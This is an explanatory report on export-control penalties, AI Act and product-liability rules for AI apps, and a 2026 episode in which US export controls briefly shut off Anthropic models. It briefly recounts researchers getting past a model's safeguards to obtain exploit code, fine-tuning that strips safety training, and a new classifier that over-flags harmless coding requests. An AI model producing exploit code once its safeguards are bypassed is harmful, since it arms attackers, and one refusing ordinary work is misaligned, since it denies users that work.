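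Applied Materials, a California maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid the maximum civil penalty in February 2026. In September 2020, BIS had sent it an is-informed letter covering certain sales to SMIC. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a general rule. Applied Materials was already planning to move some assembly to a subsidiary in South Korea in case customers such as SMIC became restricted. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea.

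Applied Materials then shipped partly built machines to Korea, finished them there and sent them on to SMIC without licences. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) counts 54 such shipments and two attempts, and names both the parent and the subsidiary. The company had applied for more than 1,100 export licences, so it had plenty of experience with the rules. It paid about $252 million, twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) says the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work at the company.

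BIS has imposed only one larger penalty, a $300 million fine on the hard drive maker Seagate over sales to Huawei (BIS, 2023). That order also named both the American company and a subsidiary in Singapore.

| Company | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value | What helped or hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | $0.4 million | $1.7 million, suspended | 4.2 | No compliance policy; limited ability to pay |
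| Exyte | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 | Reported itself |
| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 | Reported itself |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | Over $140 million, including criminal penalties | 3.1 | Staff hid the customer; did not report itself |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | Shipped after BIS's letter |

Coastal's penalty was the largest relative to its sales, because the fixed maximum per violation matters more when shipments are small. Its 18 shipments were worth about $22,000 each on average, but BIS could have fined it up to $6.7 million in total. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) reports that BIS suspended the penalty for a year because Coastal couldn't easily pay. Coastal's compliance staff also have to take a training course.

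BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025 and about $16 million for 2024. A few large cases dominate the annual totals, so the increase doesn't show that BIS caught 20 times as many violations.

### Does it pay to confess?

The German engineering company Bosch sold sensors and software to Huawei for four years without the licences it needed. Its subsidiaries had made the products outside the United States, but a US rule covered them because they were made with American technology. Other companies had warned Bosch that the rule might apply. Bosch's compliance staff didn't know the rule well enough to give accurate advice.

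Bosch eventually reported itself. In an ordinary case, BIS's guidelines set a starting penalty of up to the value of the goods, and halve that limit if the company makes a voluntary disclosure. In what BIS calls an egregious case, the starting penalty can go up to the legal maximum, or half of it after a disclosure. For Bosch's $72.4 million of goods, the limits would have been roughly:

| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
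|---|---|---|
| Company reports itself | $36.2 million | $72.4 million |
| BIS finds out another way | $72.4 million | $144.7 million |

BIS (2026) settled with Bosch for $36,184,680, half the value of the goods. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, crediting Bosch's prompt disclosure, its cooperation and the improvements it made afterwards (*National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*). The penalty was still more than three times Bosch's $11.4 million profit from the sales. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites the case as a warning about mistakes that aren't wilful.

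A disclosure earns this credit only if BIS receives it before the government has learned about the violation elsewhere and started investigating. Senior management has to authorise it. For a significant violation, the company sends a short notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports. It can still refer the case to prosecutors.

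Whether disclosure pays depends on the chance of getting caught. Take a $1 million shipment that BIS would treat as an ordinary violation. Reporting it costs up to $500,000. BIS counts a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation against the company, so suppose it would treat the hidden violation as egregious and impose the $2 million maximum. A company that cared only about the expected fine would then report itself if the chance of discovery was above 25%, because

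0.25 × $2 million = $500,000.

The real chance may be lower than that for many shipments, because BIS inspects so few. This calculation also leaves out the threat of prosecution or a denial order, which makes disclosure more attractive, especially for a company like Applied Materials, which earned about 90% of its revenue abroad.

A compliance programme can also reduce a penalty, but only if it works. BIS considers whether the programme suited the company's risks, whether it uncovered the problem and what the company did next. Cadence's export control officer spotted the military university immediately, and Applied Materials had a large compliance operation, but the sales went ahead at both companies. Under a similar system, the founders of the homework app would get little credit for terms of service they had copied.

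BIS's guidelines also help to decide when zero data retention would amount to self-blinding. BIS considers whether a company set up an arrangement to shield itself from knowledge, or for "other legitimate reasons" that happened to make knowledge hard to obtain. A lab would have a good reason to store nothing for a hospital that needs privacy, but a much weaker one for offering the same terms to an anonymous reseller.

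### A maker, a distributor and a reseller

An American company sells $1 million of industrial sensors to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Hong Kong, which ships them to a Chinese factory on the Entity List. Nobody gets a licence. The sensors were made in the United States, so American export rules apply to every sale.

In the first version, the reseller tells everyone that the sensors are for a bottling plant, and nothing about the order looks odd. In the second, the reseller's purchase order includes an alias of the listed factory. The distributor sends the order to the maker and a freight forwarder, and nobody asks about the alias.

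| Party | No red flags | Red flag ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Probably no penalty; some risk if the order was for the factory from the start | Civil penalty for exporting without a licence or helping the reseller; prosecution if staff knew it was illegal |
| Distributor | Much the same as the maker | Much the same as the maker |
| Reseller | Civil penalty at least; prosecution if it knew it was breaking the law | The same, since the others' carelessness is no excuse |
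| Freight forwarder | Probably no penalty | Civil penalty if it knew or avoided knowing; prosecution if it acted wilfully |

The maker's risk in the first version depends on when the resale was arranged. If the distributor bought the sensors for its warehouse and found the reseller months later, the maker's own export was lawful. If the distributor ordered them to fill the factory's order, the listed factory was already the end user when the sensors left the United States, so the maker needed a licence even though the reseller had deceived it. BIS would probably not punish a maker that had checked the order properly, but it could, because liability is strict.

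In the second version, the maker can't defend itself by pointing out that the distributor saw the same purchase order. BIS can fine each company up to the maximum for its own violation, rather than dividing one penalty among them, so the total can be several times the value of the sensors.

Penalties are harder to collect from a reseller than from an American maker, which has offices and bank accounts in the United States. The reseller may be two people in a rented room in Hong Kong. BIS can cut the reseller off from American goods, but its owners can start another company. The charging letter in the Coastal case is addressed only to Coastal, although two Chinese distributors had handled the sales. Because American makers are easier to punish, they have the strongest reason to check what their distributors do.

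The maker could protect itself partly through a contract that forbids the distributor to supply listed companies and requires it to repay any fine. These terms might help the maker show it had been careful and recover some money if the distributor could pay. But BIS could still fine the maker for what its own staff did and knew, and no repayment could make up for losing the right to export. If the law on AI misuse worked like export law, terms making builders responsible for their users wouldn't protect a lab that had ignored a complaint about the homework app.

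## Who is liable when an AI application is misused?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a single law that divides liability for AI misuse. In the EU, the AI Act sets duties for labs and builders and lets authorities fine them, while a separate directive on defective products lets injured people claim compensation. In the US, an injured person mostly relies on tort law, which decides when one party must pay for harm to another. Under either system, the builder is usually the easiest company to sue. A claim against the lab is harder and may depend on how much the lab knew.

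### What labs have to tell builders

The AI Act calls a company a "provider" if it puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" if it uses a system in its work. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and sells the chatbot under its own brand is the provider of that chatbot, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The founders of the homework app are therefore providers, although they have never trained a model. A school that used the app in lessons would be a deployer.

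The European Commission's *Article 53* requires labs to give builders enough documentation to understand what a model can and can't do. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* lists the minimum contents, which include the usage policies that apply to the model. So EU law requires the lab to tell the homework app's founders what they may not do with the model. But Article 53 doesn't require the lab to check that the founders have read the policy. It also doesn't require the founders to tell the lab who their users are, although a lab trying to stop misuse mostly needs information from builders.

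Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. It finds much more in the Code of Practice, which labs can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, suggests measures such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. Under the chapter, labs should also make it easy for builders and users to report serious incidents. But the chapter is mainly about very large harms, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. A student using the homework app to threaten a classmate is a matter for the builder's misuse policy, and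 the Code has no measure for labs to inspect that policy.

### When a builder takes on more duties

A builder that modifies a model enough can become the provider of a new model and take on a lab's duties. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original. If a lab trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a builder would have to use about 10²⁵ operations modifying it to cross the threshold.

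Almost no application builder will do that. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They also report that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects very few such businesses to be in scope.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though. In the same research, most of the techniques improved a model's test scores more than a fivefold increase in training would have. Other studies found that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safety training, sometimes by accident. The homework app's founders could weaken a model's refusal to write threats by fine-tuning it on friendly teenage conversations, and still stay far below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor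 the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that these smaller changes comply with the Act.

A builder also takes on more duties if its product becomes "high-risk", which depends on what the product is for. Education is one of the listed areas. A chat app that explains algebra probably isn't high-risk, but it would be if the builder sold it to schools to grade students or decide whom to admit.

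If the founders had built their app on another company's finished chatbot and then given it this new purpose, they would have replaced that company as the provider of the high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the first company must give the founders technical documentation, explain known failures and provide access for testing.

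But the first company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a usage policy might be enough. A builder that ignored it would then have to fulfil all of a provider's duties with very little of the information it needs to do so.

Another rule requires a company that supplies part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think tank report published shortly before the amendment, already treated this rule as covering models, and the amended text now names them. It also excludes general-purpose models from the exception for free and open-source components, so a developer that publishes a model's weights seems to need written agreements with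 builders it doesn't know about. It's hard to see how that would work in practice.

The Act's high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but other parts already apply. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). Since that date, chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to an AI.

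The amendment also affects who investigates. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and its model. That covers ChatGPT but not the homework app. If a parent complained about the app, a national authority would investigate it while the AI Office remained responsible for the model, so each would start with only part of the evidence.

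### Whom does the ban on "nudification" apps reach?

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban affects each party differently:

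| Party | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Builder of an app meant for undressing people in photos | Always |
| Builder of an ordinary image app | If people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without significant technical changes, and the app lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| Business that uses an image app | Only if it uses the app to make such images |
| Private person who makes an image | Usually not, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal use; criminal law may apply |
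| Lab that supplies only the model | Unclear, because the ban covers AI systems and isn't meant to stop companies from developing the underlying capability |
| App store | Not as a mere distributor; the Commission is questioning Google and Apple under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |

The operators of the apps disguised as workout coaches would be in the first row. But they already hid from Apple's reviewers, and a large fine won't deter people the authorities can't find.

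The second row matters more for honest companies. Suppose the homework app adds an image generator for history posters, and a student uses it to undress a classmate in a photo. The founders haven't automatically broken the law. The amendment lists many possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a way to report problems. What counts as reasonable depends on the system and how the company released it.

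The builder also needs measures to correct misuse that it observes or that someone reports. If the classmate reports the image and nobody reads the report, the founders will struggle to show that their safeguards were adequate. This is one of the few rules that make enforcing a builder's misuse policy a legal question as well as a matter of its contract with the lab.

The lab's position may soon become clearer, because the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. A lab that offers an image generator on its own website is plainly a provider of an AI system. The case is harder when a lab's model receives the request through a gateway and returns the image without the lab knowing which app will show it.

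### Claiming for a defective app

An injured student could seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, because the AI Act's fines don't compensate victims. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a student who was merely upset by a chatbot couldn't claim.

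A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after the sale. Courts also consider the needs of the people the product is meant for, so the standard is stricter for a toy than for an office program. A teddy bear that tells small children where to find knives looks defective, but a family could claim only if their child was hurt.

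The directive also covers the makers of components, and a model inside someone else's app is probably a component. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, the injured person can claim compensation from the lab as well as the builder. The lab has a defence if the defect came from the builder's design or instructions. That defence would be much stronger if the builder had used the system prompt to tell the model never to refuse a request.

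If both companies are liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from either of them, though only once. This matters most when the builder is small. Suppose a court awards a student €100,000 and the company behind the homework app has only €15,000 left. If the lab isn't liable, the student gets only €15,000. If the lab is also liable, the student can collect the other €85,000 from it. The lab can then try to recover the builder's share, but the builder has no money left to pay it.

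Builders can't avoid this liability through their terms of service or by staying below the one-third threshold for modified models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines containing the threshold apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws.

A court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A lab with zero data retention may have no conversation to hand over. That protects the lab from embarrassing records, but it also prevents the lab from showing that its model refused the request.

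### Suing a lab in the United States

A lawsuit over the chatbot app Character.AI tested whether a large AI company can be liable for another company's app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the app's maker and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the app's characters, died by suicide. Google didn't run the app, but Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component and played a substantial part in building that component into the product.

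In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including this one and a claim that Google had aided the app maker's wrongdoing. The judge ruled only that Google could be liable if Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on the allegations.

The case is a warning to labs, but its facts were unusual. The app's founders had developed similar technology while working at Google, which later hired them back and licensed their company's technology. A lab that sells model access to the homework app through a gateway, and has never spoken to the app's founders, has done much less to shape the product. A claimant against that lab would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

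The Supreme Court took a narrow view of aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies knew the Islamic State used their services and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a company must take part in the wrong consciously and culpably to be liable. Offering the same service to everyone and failing to remove some people who misuse it isn't enough. The case concerned an anti-terrorism law, but the Court relied on the general law of aiding and abetting.

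A lab that serves a million students is in much the same position as Twitter was. A proxy service that helps banned customers get around a lab's checks differs because it gives them help that an ordinary business wouldn't, and the Court left room for liability in cases like that.

Blycha and colleagues cite two other decisions relevant to liability for AI products. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US court let a case proceed on the theory that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. If that argument succeeds, a supplier could be directly liable for decisions it makes on its customers' behalf. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so a builder that blames the model is also unlikely to succeed.

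California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The case concerns what OpenAI did with its own models, so a win for California wouldn't establish what a lab owes to people harmed by someone else's app. But if the court decides that a lab can be liable for monitoring too little, lawyers for those people will cite the decision.

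### A student who receives threats

Suppose one student uses the homework app to write threats to another student for three months. The second student, who also uses the app, reports the threats with its reporting button, but nobody opens the mailbox where the reports go. The second student develops an anxiety disorder, which a doctor diagnoses.

The student who sent the threats is responsible for them, but is a teenager and probably has no money. The family will therefore look at the companies:

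| | EU product liability | US tort law | What would strengthen the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Good claim if a children's app should block threats or have a working complaints system | Good claim that it carelessly ignored the reports | Records showing that the reports arrived |
| Gateway | Weak claim, since it only passed the messages on; an EU gateway might count as the importer of an American lab's model | Weak claim | Proof that it knew about the threats, or removed the lab's safeguards |
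| Lab | Possible claim if the model itself was defective | Weak claim unless the lab helped design the app or ignored a specific warning | Test results showing that the model writes threats on request |

The claim against the lab depends on whether a model that writes a threatening message is defective. The family could argue that other models refuse such requests. The lab could reply that the student asked for dialogue for a school play and copied it into a message, so almost any writing tool would have produced the same words. The lab's argument is much weaker if the student named the classmate and asked for something frightening.

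Causation is also hard to prove. The student could have written threats without help, so the family has to show that the app made the harm more likely or worse. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, and think this difficulty may be one reason. The unread reports help the family because they point to a moment when the builder could have stopped the threats by suspending an account.

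Under export law, each company pays a separate penalty to the government even if nobody was hurt. In the student's case, by contrast, all the companies together owe no more than the student's loss, at least in the EU. A company can also run a careless app for years without paying anything if no one is injured or no one sues. Liability therefore gives companies a much weaker incentive to be careful than a possible fine for every shipment does.

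### Does a lab that monitors more become more liable?

Export law punishes companies for avoiding the facts, so an exporter gains little by refusing to look. Tort law is less consistent. A lab that stores no conversations can say it never knew about the misuse, while storing and reviewing them may create the records a claimant needs.

Reed and colleagues cite an argument that a party can be fairly held accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. A lab always has some control because it can stop serving an app. Monitoring also gives the lab knowledge, which gives a court a better reason to hold it responsible.

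Here is a rough calculation of how much this could matter. Take the hundred misusers in the homework app again, and suppose that each one, if nobody stops them, harms one person, who suffers a $50,000 loss. If the lab doesn't monitor, it can rarely be shown to have done anything wrong. Say that 5% of the victims win against it. The lab's expected bill is

100 × 5% × $50,000 = $250,000.

Now suppose that the lab monitors the app with the classifier and human reviewers described earlier. It stops 81 of the misusers. The classifier misses ten, and reviewers mistakenly dismiss nine. The ten victims of the first group still win 5% of the time. But the other nine can show that the lab's own staff read the conversation and did nothing, so suppose they win 60% of the time. The bill is now

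(10 × 5% + 9 × 60%) × $50,000 = $295,000.

The lab has prevented 81% of the harm but pays $45,000 more in damages, plus the cost of monitoring. A lab that cared only about liability would therefore stop monitoring.

These percentages are invented, and 60% is pessimistic, because a reviewer can make a reasonable mistake without being negligent. Monitoring reduces the lab's damages if those nine victims win less than half the time. So a lab that monitors well and acts on what it finds probably lowers its liability, because it has far fewer victims. The liability risk is greatest for a lab that flags thousands of conversations and never reviews them.

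*Taamneh* also reduces the liability risk for labs that monitor. If knowing that some users are terrorists doesn't make a company their accomplice, then knowing that about one in ten thousand students misuses an app shouldn't either. Specific knowledge is riskier, because a lab that receives safety identifiers may know that one student has asked the app to write threats on forty evenings, and it could have blocked that student without affecting anyone else.

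Monitoring matters less to liability under the EU's product rules, because a company can be liable for a defect it knew nothing about. This gives a lab a reason to find defects before someone gets hurt.

### How a safe harbour could help

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. The United States adopted one for online services after two court decisions left a company that screened content worse off than one that didn't, which is much the same problem that labs face now. In 1991, a court found that CompuServe, an early online service, wasn't liable for a defamatory publication it carried, because it hadn't reviewed the content. In 1995, another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, largely because Prodigy screened its message boards.

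Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for what their users post and for removing material in good faith. The EU's Digital Services Act has a narrower rule, under which a service doesn't lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith. Neither law clearly covers AI labs, because both were written for companies that carry what other people write, and a model generates the text itself.

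AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, proposed something similar for the nudification ban in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026). It argued that companies with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems, provided the systems don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The final text partly follows this approach. A company with reasonable and adequate safeguards doesn't break the ban just because someone gets around them, but the safeguards must include a way to correct misuse that comes to light.

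A safe harbour for labs could work the same way. If a lab reviewed flagged conversations carefully and acted within a week on those it confirmed as misuse, its records of an honest mistake wouldn't count as proof that it knew about the misuse. In the calculation above, the nine victims whose cases the reviewers dismissed would then win about as often as the others. The lab's expected bill would fall from $295,000 to $47,500, so monitoring would clearly reduce its liability.

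Protecting the lab from liability could leave victims without compensation. If the builder has gone bankrupt, the student with the anxiety disorder may get nothing. Export law avoids much of this problem by reducing penalties for companies that report themselves instead of giving them immunity. A safe harbour could similarly protect a careful lab from fines and punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, but still require it to pay ordinary compensation. That would be fairer to victims, but labs would still have some incentive not to look for misuse.

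The conditions also have to depend on what a company does, such as whether it answers complaints, and not on its written policy.

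## What happened when export controls were applied to AI access?

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed an export licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. It couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. In November, the US government introduced a narrower rule for the chips in data centres, under which a licence depends on who owns the data centre's large customers.

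### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

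The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

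At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence for access by any foreign national, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. It also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg. The government has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

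Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. The order didn't cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but it can't distinguish a Canadian student in Texas, who is a foreign national, from an American one. Anthropic already asked some users for identity documents, but it could hardly have collected them that evening from the hundreds of millions of people it said had access.

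The controls were even harder to apply to apps built on the model. If the homework app had used Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of students whose names it didn't have. Safety identifiers distinguish one student from another but don't show nationality. The founders would have had to ask a million students for proof of citizenship or permanent residence, and Anthropic would have had to trust the results. Schools couldn't have helped much, because American public schools generally avoid asking about immigration status.

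Small errors could also have been expensive. Suppose that 50,000 of the app's students were foreign nationals and that the founders' check correctly identified 99% of them. The other 500 would still have had access. A company can break the licensing rules without knowing it, so the maximum civil penalty would have been

500 × $374,474 ≈ $187 million

for one app, counting only one violation per student. The government would probably never have imposed such a fine. But a lab that had just received a threat of prosecution had good reason not to rely on a check that was 99% accurate.

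### What builders lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most builders could switch to an older one. For builders that used a gateway, the switch may have happened automatically. But a system prompt that works well with one model can work badly with another, and builders had no time to test their apps before the switch.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Its complaint describes Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). TechSpot reports that Legion said each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so it's hard to judge how much Legion depended on it. Still, Legion was an American company that had lost a product it was paying for, and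 nobody had accused it of misuse.

Law firms expected the problem to extend to businesses that build on AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised both AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality. A bank whose only users are its employees could manage this, but a consumer app would have to ask every user for a document before answering even routine questions.

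The order applied to only one lab. If Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, a foreign attacker could have switched to it that evening. An American attacker could also have exploited Fable 5's weakness as easily as a foreign attacker could. The government objected to a faulty safeguard, but export law let it control only who received the technology.

### Trusted partners, and the conditions for return

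On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, could use it again. Lutnick named them in an annex to his letter and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, which most builders had been using, remained unavailable.

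The exemption removed the need to establish each user's nationality. The government approved an organisation, much as it approves validated end users for chips, and relied on the organisation to control who used the model. This is reasonable for an electricity company, which has employment records for everyone it gives access to. It wouldn't have worked for the homework app, because students aren't employees and nothing in the quoted wording allowed an approved company to pass access on to foreign customers.

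Approving partners also requires judging their connections. Semafor reports that US officials had worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A reputable organisation with a lawful purpose can still share staff, owners or systems with someone the government wants to exclude.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three conditions that Anthropic accepted, based on a letter seen by Reuters:

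- It would look for security risks and deal with them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. None of the reported conditions required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality or find out who was using its customers' apps. But Anthropic can report malicious activity, as it promised, only if it can see it, and it sees much less when an app hides its users behind a gateway.

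Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Builders that bought directly from Anthropic regained access first, while those that used AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services.

Builders outside the United States learned that the US government could cut them off from their supplier without notice. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described this power as a "kill switch" and called for the EU to secure its own AI. A European builder could protect itself by keeping an open-weight model on its own servers.

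### Is using a model an export?

For years, US export controls did not seem to cover remote access to computing power or software. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that renting out computing power isn't an export because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS added that the provider "is not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer" (quoted by Timewell, a Japanese website). BIS (2014) kept to this position when it considered online stores whose customers run a program in the cloud without downloading it.

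These opinions didn't let providers ignore what they knew. Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* explains that a provider doesn't have to police its servers, but BIS will hold it responsible for anything it does know. By rough analogy, a lab wouldn't have to ask every student for a passport, but it couldn't justify helping a customer after learning that the customer was exporting controlled technology.

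The government gave two legal grounds for the June letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

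The military intelligence ground is a poor justification for banning every foreigner. It doesn't explain why a Canadian lawyer couldn't use Fable 5, even though attackers working for Chinese intelligence might well want it. Neither ground establishes that using a model counts as exporting it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But there has to be a "release" of technology or source code, the version of a program that people write and read. A Fable 5 user gets answers to questions but never sees the source code or the model's weights. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release.

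The government could reply that enough answers do reveal the technology. Chinese labs sent Claude millions of questions to train their own models, so access can eventually transfer some of a model's abilities. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the rules on deemed exports still don't cover object code. The comparison seems persuasive for an ordinary user who asks a few questions a day but less so for a company with thousands of fake accounts, although the letter didn't distinguish between the two.

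Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which might include tools for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool could therefore itself be controlled technology, and the lab clearly sends it to the user. But this argument would make only some answers exports. To justify barring all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not any type of answer.

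Congress seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown treats it as evidence that BIS needed new authority. That isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. But together with BIS's own opinions, the bill makes the government's position look weak.

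Legion's lawsuit could have settled whether the directive was lawful. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the law allowed. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to cancel, and there is no sign of a ruling. The government could therefore try the same thing again. A doubtful legal basis may not matter much in practice, since Anthropic complied within hours despite disagreeing with the order. A lab may prefer to lose some weeks of sales rather than risk criminal charges for ignoring an order that turns out to be lawful.

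### The November rule on data centres

The rule that took effect on 19 November targets customers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It aims to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Because chips are physical goods and BIS has controlled their export for years, the rule avoids much of the argument about whether access is an export.

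To see why the threshold of 12 million units is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, multiply the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the calculation is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That's about 95 servers with eight chips each, less than a twentieth of the 2,107 servers that Super Micro's inspectors thought they had counted. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast, so about 330 of those chips would reach the threshold.

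Few application builders need that much. If the homework app ran its own model, its 100 million requests a month would average about 39 a second. With 760 chips, each would get one request about every 20 seconds, and a chip can work on many requests at once. So even a Chinese-owned app with a million students would probably stay well below the threshold. The rule is meant for customers that train advanced models or run them on a very large scale.

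### Following the chips down the chain

Suppose an American company sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. The data centre rents 1,000 of them to a cloud reseller in Singapore, which rents 800 to a company with a Chinese parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security covers "direct or indirect access", so the reseller doesn't remove the need for a licence. If the American company knew about this plan, it needed a licence before it shipped the chips.

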